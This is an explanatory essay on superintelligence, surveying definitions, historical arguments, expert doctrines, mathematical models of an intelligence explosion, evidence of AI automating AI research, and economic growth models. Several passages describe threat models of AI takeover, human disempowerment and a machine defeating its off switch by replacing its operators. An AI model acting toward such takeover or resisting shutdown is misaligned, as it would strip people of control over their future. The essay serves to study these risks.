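# What superintelligence would do to human society: the arguments and evidence on human dominance and survival

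## What is being claimed, and by whom

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best human performance in practically every kind of intellectual work, from physics to persuasion. Nobody has built one, but philosophers, computer scientists and economists have argued for decades about what would happen if somebody did. Some claim that society would change at least as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution, that people would no longer decide what happens on Earth, and that everyone might die. Others, including some of the most decorated researchers in the field, think these claims are badly mistaken. Still others expect the same technology to defeat most diseases within about a decade.

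### The terms

The oldest definition of superintelligence still in use comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good wrote that human survival depended on building one early.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to establish the word "superintelligence" as it is now used. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and general wisdom among those fields, as well as creativity in science. A program that excelled only at mathematics would therefore not qualify. The definition leaves open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies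 and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are not intellects. They also do many things worse than one person does; for example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. This is more plausible than it may sound because computer components can be ten million times faster than neurons, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains, as the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* entry puts it. Today's companies fall short of that, but the difference is one of degree. A quality superintelligence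 is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. Bostrom thought that any of the three could eventually produce the other two. For newcomers, the distinction is probably most useful for broadening the idea of superintelligence beyond a single brain, since a very large, well-organised population of expert-level programs might also qualify.

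What a machine can do and what it does to society are different matters, and the second has its own yardstick. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, was explaining the priorities of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He called AI "transformative" if it brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He then offered more concrete tests, any one of which would do:

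- AI that could perform, unaided, every function of human scientists in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI that could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages.
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that was itself the main driver of the transition.

None of these requires a machine that beats people at everything, so transformative change could come without superintelligence. The bar is still very high. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contrasts transformative change with the business changes that consulting firms describe. It says that even AI surveillance that could help authoritarian governments suppress dissent would fall far short. Open Philanthropy later found that most people who encountered its definition misunderstood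 it, and partly blamed talk of a "4th industrial revolution".

Much of the argument about whether such a change would go well is about alignment. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) calls an AI system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. An aligned AI is therefore not necessarily good, since one that faithfully serves a dictator is aligned with the dictator. A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers or users intended. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved.

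### Three questions, several outcomes

Superintelligence raises three separate questions: how large and fast the change would be, who would hold power afterwards, and whether people would survive. Writers on every side tend to answer one and let the reader assume the answers to the others. The Industrial Revolution was an enormous change that helped some states rule others, but it didn't put machines in charge of people. After superintelligence, power could pass to AI systems, or to the government, company or small group that controls them, or it could stay about as widely spread as it is now. Whoever ends up with power may or may not have a reason to kill everyone else.

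The bad outcomes also differ. Extinction means that no people remain. In an irreversible collapse, some people survive, but civilisation never recovers. In disempowerment, humanity loses real influence over its own future, which can happen whether or not people survive and live well.

An example of the last possibility, in which people are rich but disempowered, would be a country where AI systems run the firms, draft the laws, and staff the police and the army. Every citizen receives a generous income and excellent medicine, and lives to a hundred and ten. Elections still take place, but the systems carry out only the results that suit plans already made. Nobody needs the citizens' work, taxes or military service, so a strike or a tax revolt would inconvenience no one. If the income stopped, the citizens could do nothing about it.

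Published estimates are hard to interpret when these outcomes are combined. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) reproduces a list of estimates of the risk that humanity goes extinct after losing control of superintelligence. The list gives 10 to 25 per cent for Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, but his remark was about something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation, including through deliberate misuse and conflict between states. The entry of 50 per cent for Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has an even weaker basis. An interviewer asked whether he was optimistic about finding a good way forward, and he replied that he was "kind of 50-50". On another occasion he put the chance of extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent.

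### From Butler to Bostrom

The worry about dominance is older than the computer. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in a Christchurch, New Zealand, newspaper in June 1863, Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". He expected people to survive, becoming to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and probably to be better off, because the machines would need them as feeders, physicians and midwives. But he recognized that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce without help, and he called for the destruction of every machine. It is hard to tell how far he was joking, since the letter also considers the courtship of steam engines. Even so, he had already treated human dominance and human survival as separate questions, and he thought survival depended on people remaining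 useful to the machines.

In 1951, Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that at some stage we should "expect the machines to take control", as quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments. I. J. Good argued that if designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine better than people at all such activities could design an even better machine. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration of AI progress that occurs because AI does the work of improving AI. The first such machine, he wrote, would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was unsure that it would be. In 1959 he had written that the outcome might be utopia or the extermination of the human race. By 1970 he was warning that an off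 switch would not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave up the hope that a superintelligent machine would be docile. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He named physical extinction as one possibility, and perhaps not the most frightening. Burden and colleagues recount that the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe". Burden and colleagues think the scepticism was reasonable, since nobody had yet backed these speculations with a formal theory or observations.

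Bostrom's 1998 paper was mainly about when hardware would match the brain. Over the next sixteen years, he and others restated the older worries in terms of decision theory, treating an advanced AI as an agent that pursues a goal. His 2014 book gathered the results, including two ideas that come up constantly in later work. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation.

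The dates predicted in these texts have a poor to middling record. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 has not yet passed.

In December 2026, AI is superhuman at some things and unreliable at others. Leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Amadori and colleagues cited a task length of fifteen minutes for February 2025. AI has also solved long-standing open problems in mathematics and does a growing share of AI research. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires more than this, namely superiority in "practically every field", including general wisdom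 and social skills.

### The positions

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. They are not neutral. They work at ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence, and at Conjecture, an AI safety company, and they finish by urging international coordination. But they quote the holders of each view at length, so readers can easily check the sorting.

According to the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Its clearest proponent is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Adherents of the extinction doctrine, of whom Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best known, agree with him about how fast the technology will advance and how powerful it will become, but disagree that its builder will stay in control. They expect superintelligence to arrive before anyone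 has solved alignment, and humanity to die out or permanently lose its power.

Adherents of the replacement doctrine reject the premise that the other two doctrines share. They expect AI to take over some or nearly all human labour while states, markets and property continue in recognisable form. They include Yann LeCun, who like Hinton holds a Turing Award, and the investor Marc Andreessen. Adherents disagree about the effect on workers. LeCun expects AI to create new jobs, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that the price of labour will fall toward zero.

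Amodei appears under all three headings. He has written about democracies turning an AI lead into a "durable advantage", given the estimate of catastrophe quoted above, and written the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which the review classes under replacement. The review acknowledges that its categories overlap. Amodei is hard to place partly because there are also too few categories, since two further positions deserve their own.

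One claim concerns gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence through many ordinary decisions to rely on AI rather than through a takeover, in which AI systems seize power against human will. Its main proponents are Jan Kulveit and Raymond Douglas. Amadori and colleagues treat it as one route within the extinction doctrine, but this classification obscures that gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI systems to rebel.

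The other is great benefit. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines the defeat of most diseases and perhaps a doubling of the human lifespan, much of it within five to ten years. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has long been similarly hopeful. It is odd to class this with the view that AI will leave the basic order of things alone, because a century of medical progress in a decade would plausibly meet Karnofsky's yardstick. These optimists are closer to Yudkowsky than to LeCun on the size of the change.

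The field can also be mapped by argument. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024), a list for the research group AI Impacts, gives objections to each argument. Four concern AI that outdoes people: capable agents with the wrong goals, AI as a rival "second species", people ceding decisions to better deciders, and events moving too fast for human choice. Two others would apply even if every AI did exactly as its user asked. A group that AI has made very powerful may want a future that everyone else would call catastrophic, and AI may speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies. The remaining four appeal to competition, expert opinion, the opacity of trained systems and the size of AI's effects. The arguments vary in quality. Against the argument from size, for instance, Grace and Young point out that electricity also has vast effects, yet nobody considers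 electricity producers an existential risk. They also warn that the ten arguments often describe the same scenario in different concepts, so they can't be counted as ten separate pieces of evidence.

### The kinds of evidence

No society has yet met a superintelligence, so its risks can't be estimated from past cases, the way engineers estimate the risk of a dam failing from dams that have failed. Karnofsky faced this problem when he tried to judge how soon transformative AI might come. The experts in surveys had mostly answered off the cuff, and the available trends, such as the falling cost of computing power, were little guide to ability. He ended up relying on long technical discussions with three researchers who were, he admitted, close friends and not a representative sample.

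Researchers have since tried many other approaches. Economists build growth models, which show what follows from assumptions about research and automation but not whether those assumptions hold. Philosophers argue from the nature of goals and power, and political theorists from how institutions behave once they no longer need people. Forecasters write scenarios and multiply step-by-step probabilities, but readers can easily mistake a vivid scenario for a likely one. Laboratories test and observe existing AI systems, which provides the only direct evidence of how AI behaves, but these systems are weaker than the ones in dispute. Surveys record what experts believe. Researchers use decision models to work out what it would be reasonable to do given this uncertainty, and the results depend heavily on how one values the possible futures. Because these methods go wrong in different ways, agreement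 between a growth model and a laboratory test should count for more than agreement between two philosophical arguments that share a premise.

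## How fast AI could improve itself: the mathematical models

Good argued that there would be an intelligence explosion because each machine could design a better one. This is a reason to expect progress to continue, but it does not show that the gains would be large or that each would come faster than the last. If each gain were half the size of the one before, even an endless series of them would total only twice the first gain.

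The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a stricter form in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He wrote "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards.
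3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades. Every line of the argument also assumes that nothing gets in the way, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest in building successors. He supported the second premise by arguing that people would probably create AI by a method they could improve, for instance with better hardware or algorithms. The third premise repeats this step many times, which depends on what he called a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. If a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can always build another that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the gains compound.

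In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but he rejects the growth that an intelligence explosion requires. That growth would have to be very fast and last until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he thinks a claim of such unusual growth needs correspondingly strong evidence. Compounding alone isn't enough, he points out, because at 2 per cent a year a thousandfold gain takes almost 350 years. So the dispute is about how fast growth would be and how long it would last, which Chalmers's premises mostly leave open.

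### The growth equation

Let A stand for how good AI is, and dA/dt for how fast A is rising. If AI does the research that improves AI, then dA/dt depends on A itself. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the form that economists usually give this relationship:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here k is a constant, and the exponent r determines how much faster progress becomes as AI improves. Each time A doubles, progress becomes 2^r times as fast.

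- If r equals 1, doubling A doubles the speed. A grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth.
- If r is between 0 and 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed. With r = 1/2, for example, A grows with the square of time. The absolute gains still get bigger, but the percentage growth rate falls.
- If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

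The last case has a strange consequence, which is easiest to see with r = 2. Dividing both sides of dA/dt = kA² by A² and integrating from a starting value A₀ gives

A(t) = A₀ / (1 − kA₀t)

The bottom of the fraction reaches zero, and A becomes infinite, when t = 1/(kA₀). Suppose A starts at 1 and k is a quarter per year. Then A reaches 2 after two years, 4 after three years and 8 after three and a half, and becomes infinite at four years. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process with this timetable in 1985. If computers take two years to double in speed, and the researchers who design them are programs running on those computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on.

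Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to actually become infinite. Hardware, algorithms and training data all have limits, and a curve that fits well at first may stop fitting long before the singularity, just as a bacterial colony grows exponentially only until it runs short of food. Supporters of these models claim only that the curve might fit for a while.

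Thorstad thinks "a while" is the weak point. His example is world population, which grew exponentially or faster for part of the twentieth century. A well-known model from 1960 projected an infinite population by 2026. The actual figure is a little over eight billion, and the United Nations has projected that it will level off. The example is a fair reason not to extend a curve simply because it has fitted so far. But how long the curve fits matters less than how far A can rise before it levels off. In the example above, A goes from 8 to 1,000 in just under six months, so a curve that fitted for only four years could still include an enormous gain. World population, by contrast, rose only two-and-a-half-fold between 1900 and 1975. Nobody knows whether AI's growth would be more like the example above or more like world population.

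### Where the exponent comes from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research produces new technology:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In this equation L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 in Jones's theory, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 1/2, it takes four times as many researchers to double the speed of progress. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. He cites the number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research, which fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. If the number of researchers is fixed and β is above zero, technology can't sustain even exponential growth.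 Jones suggested that it had grown exponentially in the past because the population, and with it the number of researchers, kept growing.

AI changes the equation because better AI means more researchers. If C is the amount of computing power (usually just "compute") and A is how efficiently AI uses it, then the AI workforce is L = CA. Twice the efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Putting CA in place of L gives

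dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With compute held constant, this reduces to the growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, meaning the extra researchers from each improvement more than make up for the growing difficulty of the next one.

Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find therefore does not rule out explosive growth. It shows that β is above zero, which the model already assumes, but not that β is greater than λ. One of his own examples, economists' finding that semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, suggests that β is smaller than λ. Over the same period, at one doubling every two years, computer chips improved roughly three-million-fold. If λ is 1, those two figures imply a β of only about 0.2. That estimate is probably too favourable to an explosion, because the economists counted spending on equipment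 as well as on researchers, while a software-driven explosion would have to come from more researchers alone.

Ord also acknowledges that the derivation describes growth in the number of AI researchers but not in their intelligence, so he calls this an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats it as something like a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

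### Growth without a singularity

In the usual equation, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is partly an artifact of the equation's form. If dA/dt = A log A, doubling A more than doubles the speed of progress, so growth is faster than exponential, but A stays finite at every future date. The solution is A(t) = A₀^(e^t), so the logarithm of A grows exponentially. Something like this could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number of researchers grew.

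The general test for a singularity is to add up the time each small gain takes. If the total time to reach infinity is finite, there is a singularity.

| dA/dt proportional to | How A grows over time | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| a constant | in a straight line | No |
| √A | with the square of time | No |
| A | exponentially | No |
| A log A | as an exponential of an exponential | No |
| A² | as 1/(t* − t), where t* is a fixed date | Yes |

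Very few equations fall in the gap between exponential growth and a singularity, and Ord admits that this alone would be little more than a footnote. His more important correction is that the equations treat improvement as continuous, but a new AI system has to be designed, trained and put to work before it can help to build the next one. Ord calls the time for one round of this the generation time. If it never falls below three months, there can be at most four rounds a year. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so A can't become infinite by any particular date.

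A singularity requires the rounds to shorten fast enough that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. Rounds lasting one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on would all be over within two years. Rounds lasting one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, because their total length grows without limit. Once the rounds shorten fast enough, the size of each gain hardly matters, and even adding the same fixed amount to A each round would produce a singularity.

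In practice, the time each round of improvement takes varies widely. Ord estimates that designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology would take decades, while improving the main training process takes months and improving the scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools) can take seconds. The fast rounds improve only a small part of the whole process, so their gains would soon run out unless the slower parts improved too. Ord therefore finds a different path plausible, in which growth speeds up as AI takes over the research and shortens the rounds, settles into a much faster exponential once they can get no shorter, and eventually levels off.

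Ord stresses that none of this makes the process safe. A constant tenfold speed-up has no singularity but would still pack a decade of progress into every year. His results also show why an explosion would be harder to recognise. If monthly growth went from 10 per cent to 20 to 30 and kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, it would never reach a singularity, though it would look as if it were approaching one. The choice of measure can also mislead. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes a widely used "time horizon", the length of task that AI can complete. Ord notes that it could in principle go to infinity simply because a system had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test.

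### What the historical estimates imply

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) apply the model to data in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They use the letter r for λ divided by β, whereas Ord uses it for his exponent, so theirs is called ρ (rho) here. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but their values can differ. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.4, for instance, Ord's r is 1.4 and ρ is 2.

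The estimates of ρ come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used the history of three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration. But the 90 per cent intervals are wide, at roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last rules out the possibility that progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by counting the people who published papers, which is at best a rough proxy.

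Chan and colleagues work out how fast progress would accelerate if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of A takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time software improvements have recently taken to halve the compute needed for training. Nine doublings then take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

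This calculation deserves some suspicion. In the same equation, A becomes infinite less than two months later, so the tenfold speed-up falls on the part of the curve where the model is least believable. The λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the speed of progress by about 2.6, whereas in Jones's theory the multiple can't exceed 2. A possible explanation, raised by Chan and colleagues, is that compute was growing rapidly at the same time and some of its effect was attributed to researchers. If λ is instead set to 1 and ρ stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months, which is not very different. The result depends much more on whether ρ is above 1.

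ρ might also be higher than estimated, because most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, and because one brilliant AI researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. The potential workforce is large. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI has enough compute to run the equivalent of between 2 million and 200 million researchers, provided that expert-level AI needs about as much compute to run as today's systems.

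### What could hold it back

Researchers need compute to test their ideas. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not by themselves remove this limit, because they would reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. But nobody knows whether experiments must grow this way, and researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests.

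AI could also ease a shortage of compute by choosing better experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 AI models eight open-ended research problems and measured how much experimental compute each model needed to match the best attempt by a human expert. They recruited 24 experts, with at least two for each problem. A model that reaches the expert's score with half the compute counts as twice as efficient. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5 months), compared with every 14 months before that. The evidence for this acceleration comes from only eight problems and less than a year of data. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems themselves, so they did not test whether AI can pick problems worth solving.

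Data may run short as well. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even today's pace of progress beyond 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them. In mathematics and programming, developers get round this by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. AI research suits this method quite well, and much better than biology does, because an AI agent can change some code and quickly see whether the result is better.

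Some tasks may also be hard to automate. If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only ten times faster. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that an intelligence explosion could still happen if automation of both software and hardware research advanced quickly enough, but they know of no data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

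Ord's generation time matters to the 17-month calculation because training runs are long. The ninth doubling in the calculation lasts about two weeks, but a major training run can take three months or more. To keep that pace, either each run would have to deliver several doublings at once, or most of the gains would have to come from improving existing models. Developers do improve models after training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

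### How much AI research AI already does

Most of the public figures come from Anthropic. Its paper *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into engineering and research. In engineering, AI already does most of the programming. Chan and colleagues report that its share of Anthropic's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The statements they cite from other companies are less precise. OpenAI says that practically every part of the company uses AI assistance, and Google says the same of almost all work that involves writing code. The systems still have obvious weaknesses. For instance, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

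Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader index in September 2026. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records. Its model Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of the work AI did. By August 2026, AI led about 26 per cent of the work, with people only supervising, and was at least a collaborator in over 90 per cent. It did none of the work entirely on its own. The share that AI led had been about 1 per cent or less in early 2026 (February according to IT之家, March according to Chan and colleagues), so the rise took about half a year. This is a remarkable change even if Claude overrated its own contribution.

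These are shares of work, but the growth equation requires the speed of progress, which can be very different. Anthropic had also reported an eightfold increase in code output, and Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), estimated how much more research that would produce. If programming once took half of a researcher's time, and other work can partly substitute for it, a standard economic formula gives 8^(1/2), or about 2.8 times as much research. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. If the other half of the job is a strict bottleneck, faster programming can't double the output.

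Faster researchers do not speed up progress by the same amount, because progress also depends on compute. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require staff to speed up about ten times more than it had observed. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessing that a fivefold acceleration of labour would be enough. The difference matters a great deal for any forecast, and it depends on how far good researchers can make up for scarce compute.

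Surveying the researchers themselves doesn't help much. In a survey by METR (2026), participants estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, but METR gave reasons to doubt the size of these gains. In a review, METR (2026) judged that a survey of Anthropic's own staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

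A more direct approach is to measure how fast the models are improving. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause,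 and tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

That guess is the most important number in the assessment and the hardest to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Causes other than AI can also speed up progress. The research group Epoch AI found that its index of AI capabilities began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to models trained to reason step by step. METR thought such causes had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

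Even so, the acceleration is probably real, and Anthropic's own figures support this. In August, the company said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

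The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation is naive because we can't infer from a doubling of speed, while people still direct most of the work, what ρ would be once they stopped directing it. Ord's results also imply that a short stretch of data can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out.

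### From better software to a changed world

In all these equations, A measures the quality of AI software, and how that relates to intelligence is unclear. Thorstad mentions the claim that machine intelligence has grown by a factor of 33 million in fifty years, which is equivalent to doubling every two years. He reasonably asks what "intelligence" could mean if that is true. Ord adds that even unlimited compute might not produce a system that excels at tasks with no clear way to score the answers.

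The equations leave out factories, hospitals, armies and laws, so they can't by themselves predict the effects on society. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of predicting those effects with a simulation in which programs of different intelligence search for useful discoveries by testing hypotheses. A more intelligent program wastes fewer tests, but each test takes just as long. When Luuk made tests a hundred times slower, to represent physical experiments, even a program that always picked the best available hypothesis took about 900 units of time, compared with 9 in the digital version. Luuk accepts that digital work largely escapes this limit. AI research is mostly digital, so AI could improve very quickly while medicine, construction and manufacturing, which depend on trials, materials and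 permits, moved much more slowly.

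## How much the economy and technology would change: the economic models

Economists usually measure progress across the whole economy by gross world product, the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. It has grown by about 3 per cent a year since 1900. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, called growth above 30 per cent a year "explosive", and later writers have used the same threshold.

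Output that grows 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years. At 30 per cent a year, it doubles in under three years and is about 700 times as large after 25.

### The long record

Recent history gives little reason to expect growth to speed up sharply. Output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, even as electricity, antibiotics and the internet arrived. But Davidson points out that the growth of total world output has sped up over the last 10,000 years. It first passed 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. A simple curve that fits these figures reaches infinity in 2047.

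In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson describes three eras of roughly steady growth. The number of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy about every 900 years, and the industrial economy about every 15 years. Each switch to a new era multiplied the growth rate by between 60 and 250. Hanson writes that another such switch would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month, although dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months.

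The shorter times are closer to those in his original paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), where he fitted two equations to two million years of estimated output. His preferred equation puts the next doubling time at 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The other fits almost as well and gives a range from under three weeks to four years. His preferred equation also implies that the next switch should already have come, in 1976 or 1996, if the industrial era contained as many doublings as the farming or hunting era.

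Two past switches are very few to extrapolate from, and the figures are unreliable. For all but the last century or two, economic historians have to infer output from population estimates. In a debate over *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, a participant who had built a statistical model admitted that the data were so bad that mathematics might add little to "hand-wavy verbal debate". The record does show that growth rates can change by a large factor. To say whether AI could change them again, we need to explain why they changed before.

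### Workers that money can copy

Davidson attributes the long acceleration in growth to a feedback loop. For most of history, better ideas produced more food, more food supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880 the loop broke because people in richer countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose. Output could still buy more machines, but each additional machine added less without enough new workers to run it, so growth stopped accelerating and settled at a steady rate.

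AI that could do people's work would restore the loop. More output would pay for more computers, the computers would run more AI workers, and those workers would have more ideas. Without AI, the same theory predicts slower growth as the world's population levels off, and Davidson finds that outcome highly plausible too.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out when the restored loop would accelerate. Suppose output is

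Y = A × K^d

where A is technology and K is everything that investment can produce, which now includes AI workers. If copying every factory and every worker exactly doubles output, d is 1. Growth accelerates when

d + ρ > 1

Here ρ is the same return to research effort that has to exceed 1 for a software explosion. It is only about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole. But investment in machines and AI workers also drives much of the growth in the wider economy, so d needs only to exceed 0.68, and today's estimates for labour and capital together are well above that. The condition could still fail if output depended heavily on something investment can't produce, such as land.

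Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could be explosive even without new ideas, if AI workers are cheap enough to copy. They estimate that the computing power to match one human worker cost about $15,000 in 2023. At that price, an economy that reinvested a fifth of its output, which is ordinary for a rich country, would grow by 30 per cent a year. The result depends heavily on how much computing the human brain does, which nobody knows well. If the true figure is ten times higher, as some estimates suggest, the economy would have to reinvest everything it produces under the same formula. The calculation also leaves out the price of robot bodies.

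Physical limits would eventually stop such growth. Cities and other built-up land cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so even an economy that needed land in proportion to its output could grow several dozen times larger. At 30 per cent growth a year, it would run out of land in about sixteen years. Scarce land might therefore end explosive growth within a generation without preventing it from starting.

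Governments might prevent explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu think this unlikely because the rewards of defecting would be so large, and they note that England banned machinery exports during the Industrial Revolution but failed to stop smugglers. Overall, they think widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not this century. They admit that their argument applies growth models far beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

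### A century in a decade

Technology could also change much faster than measured output. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that if companies keep scaling up AI, it will more likely than not bring a century of technological progress within a decade.

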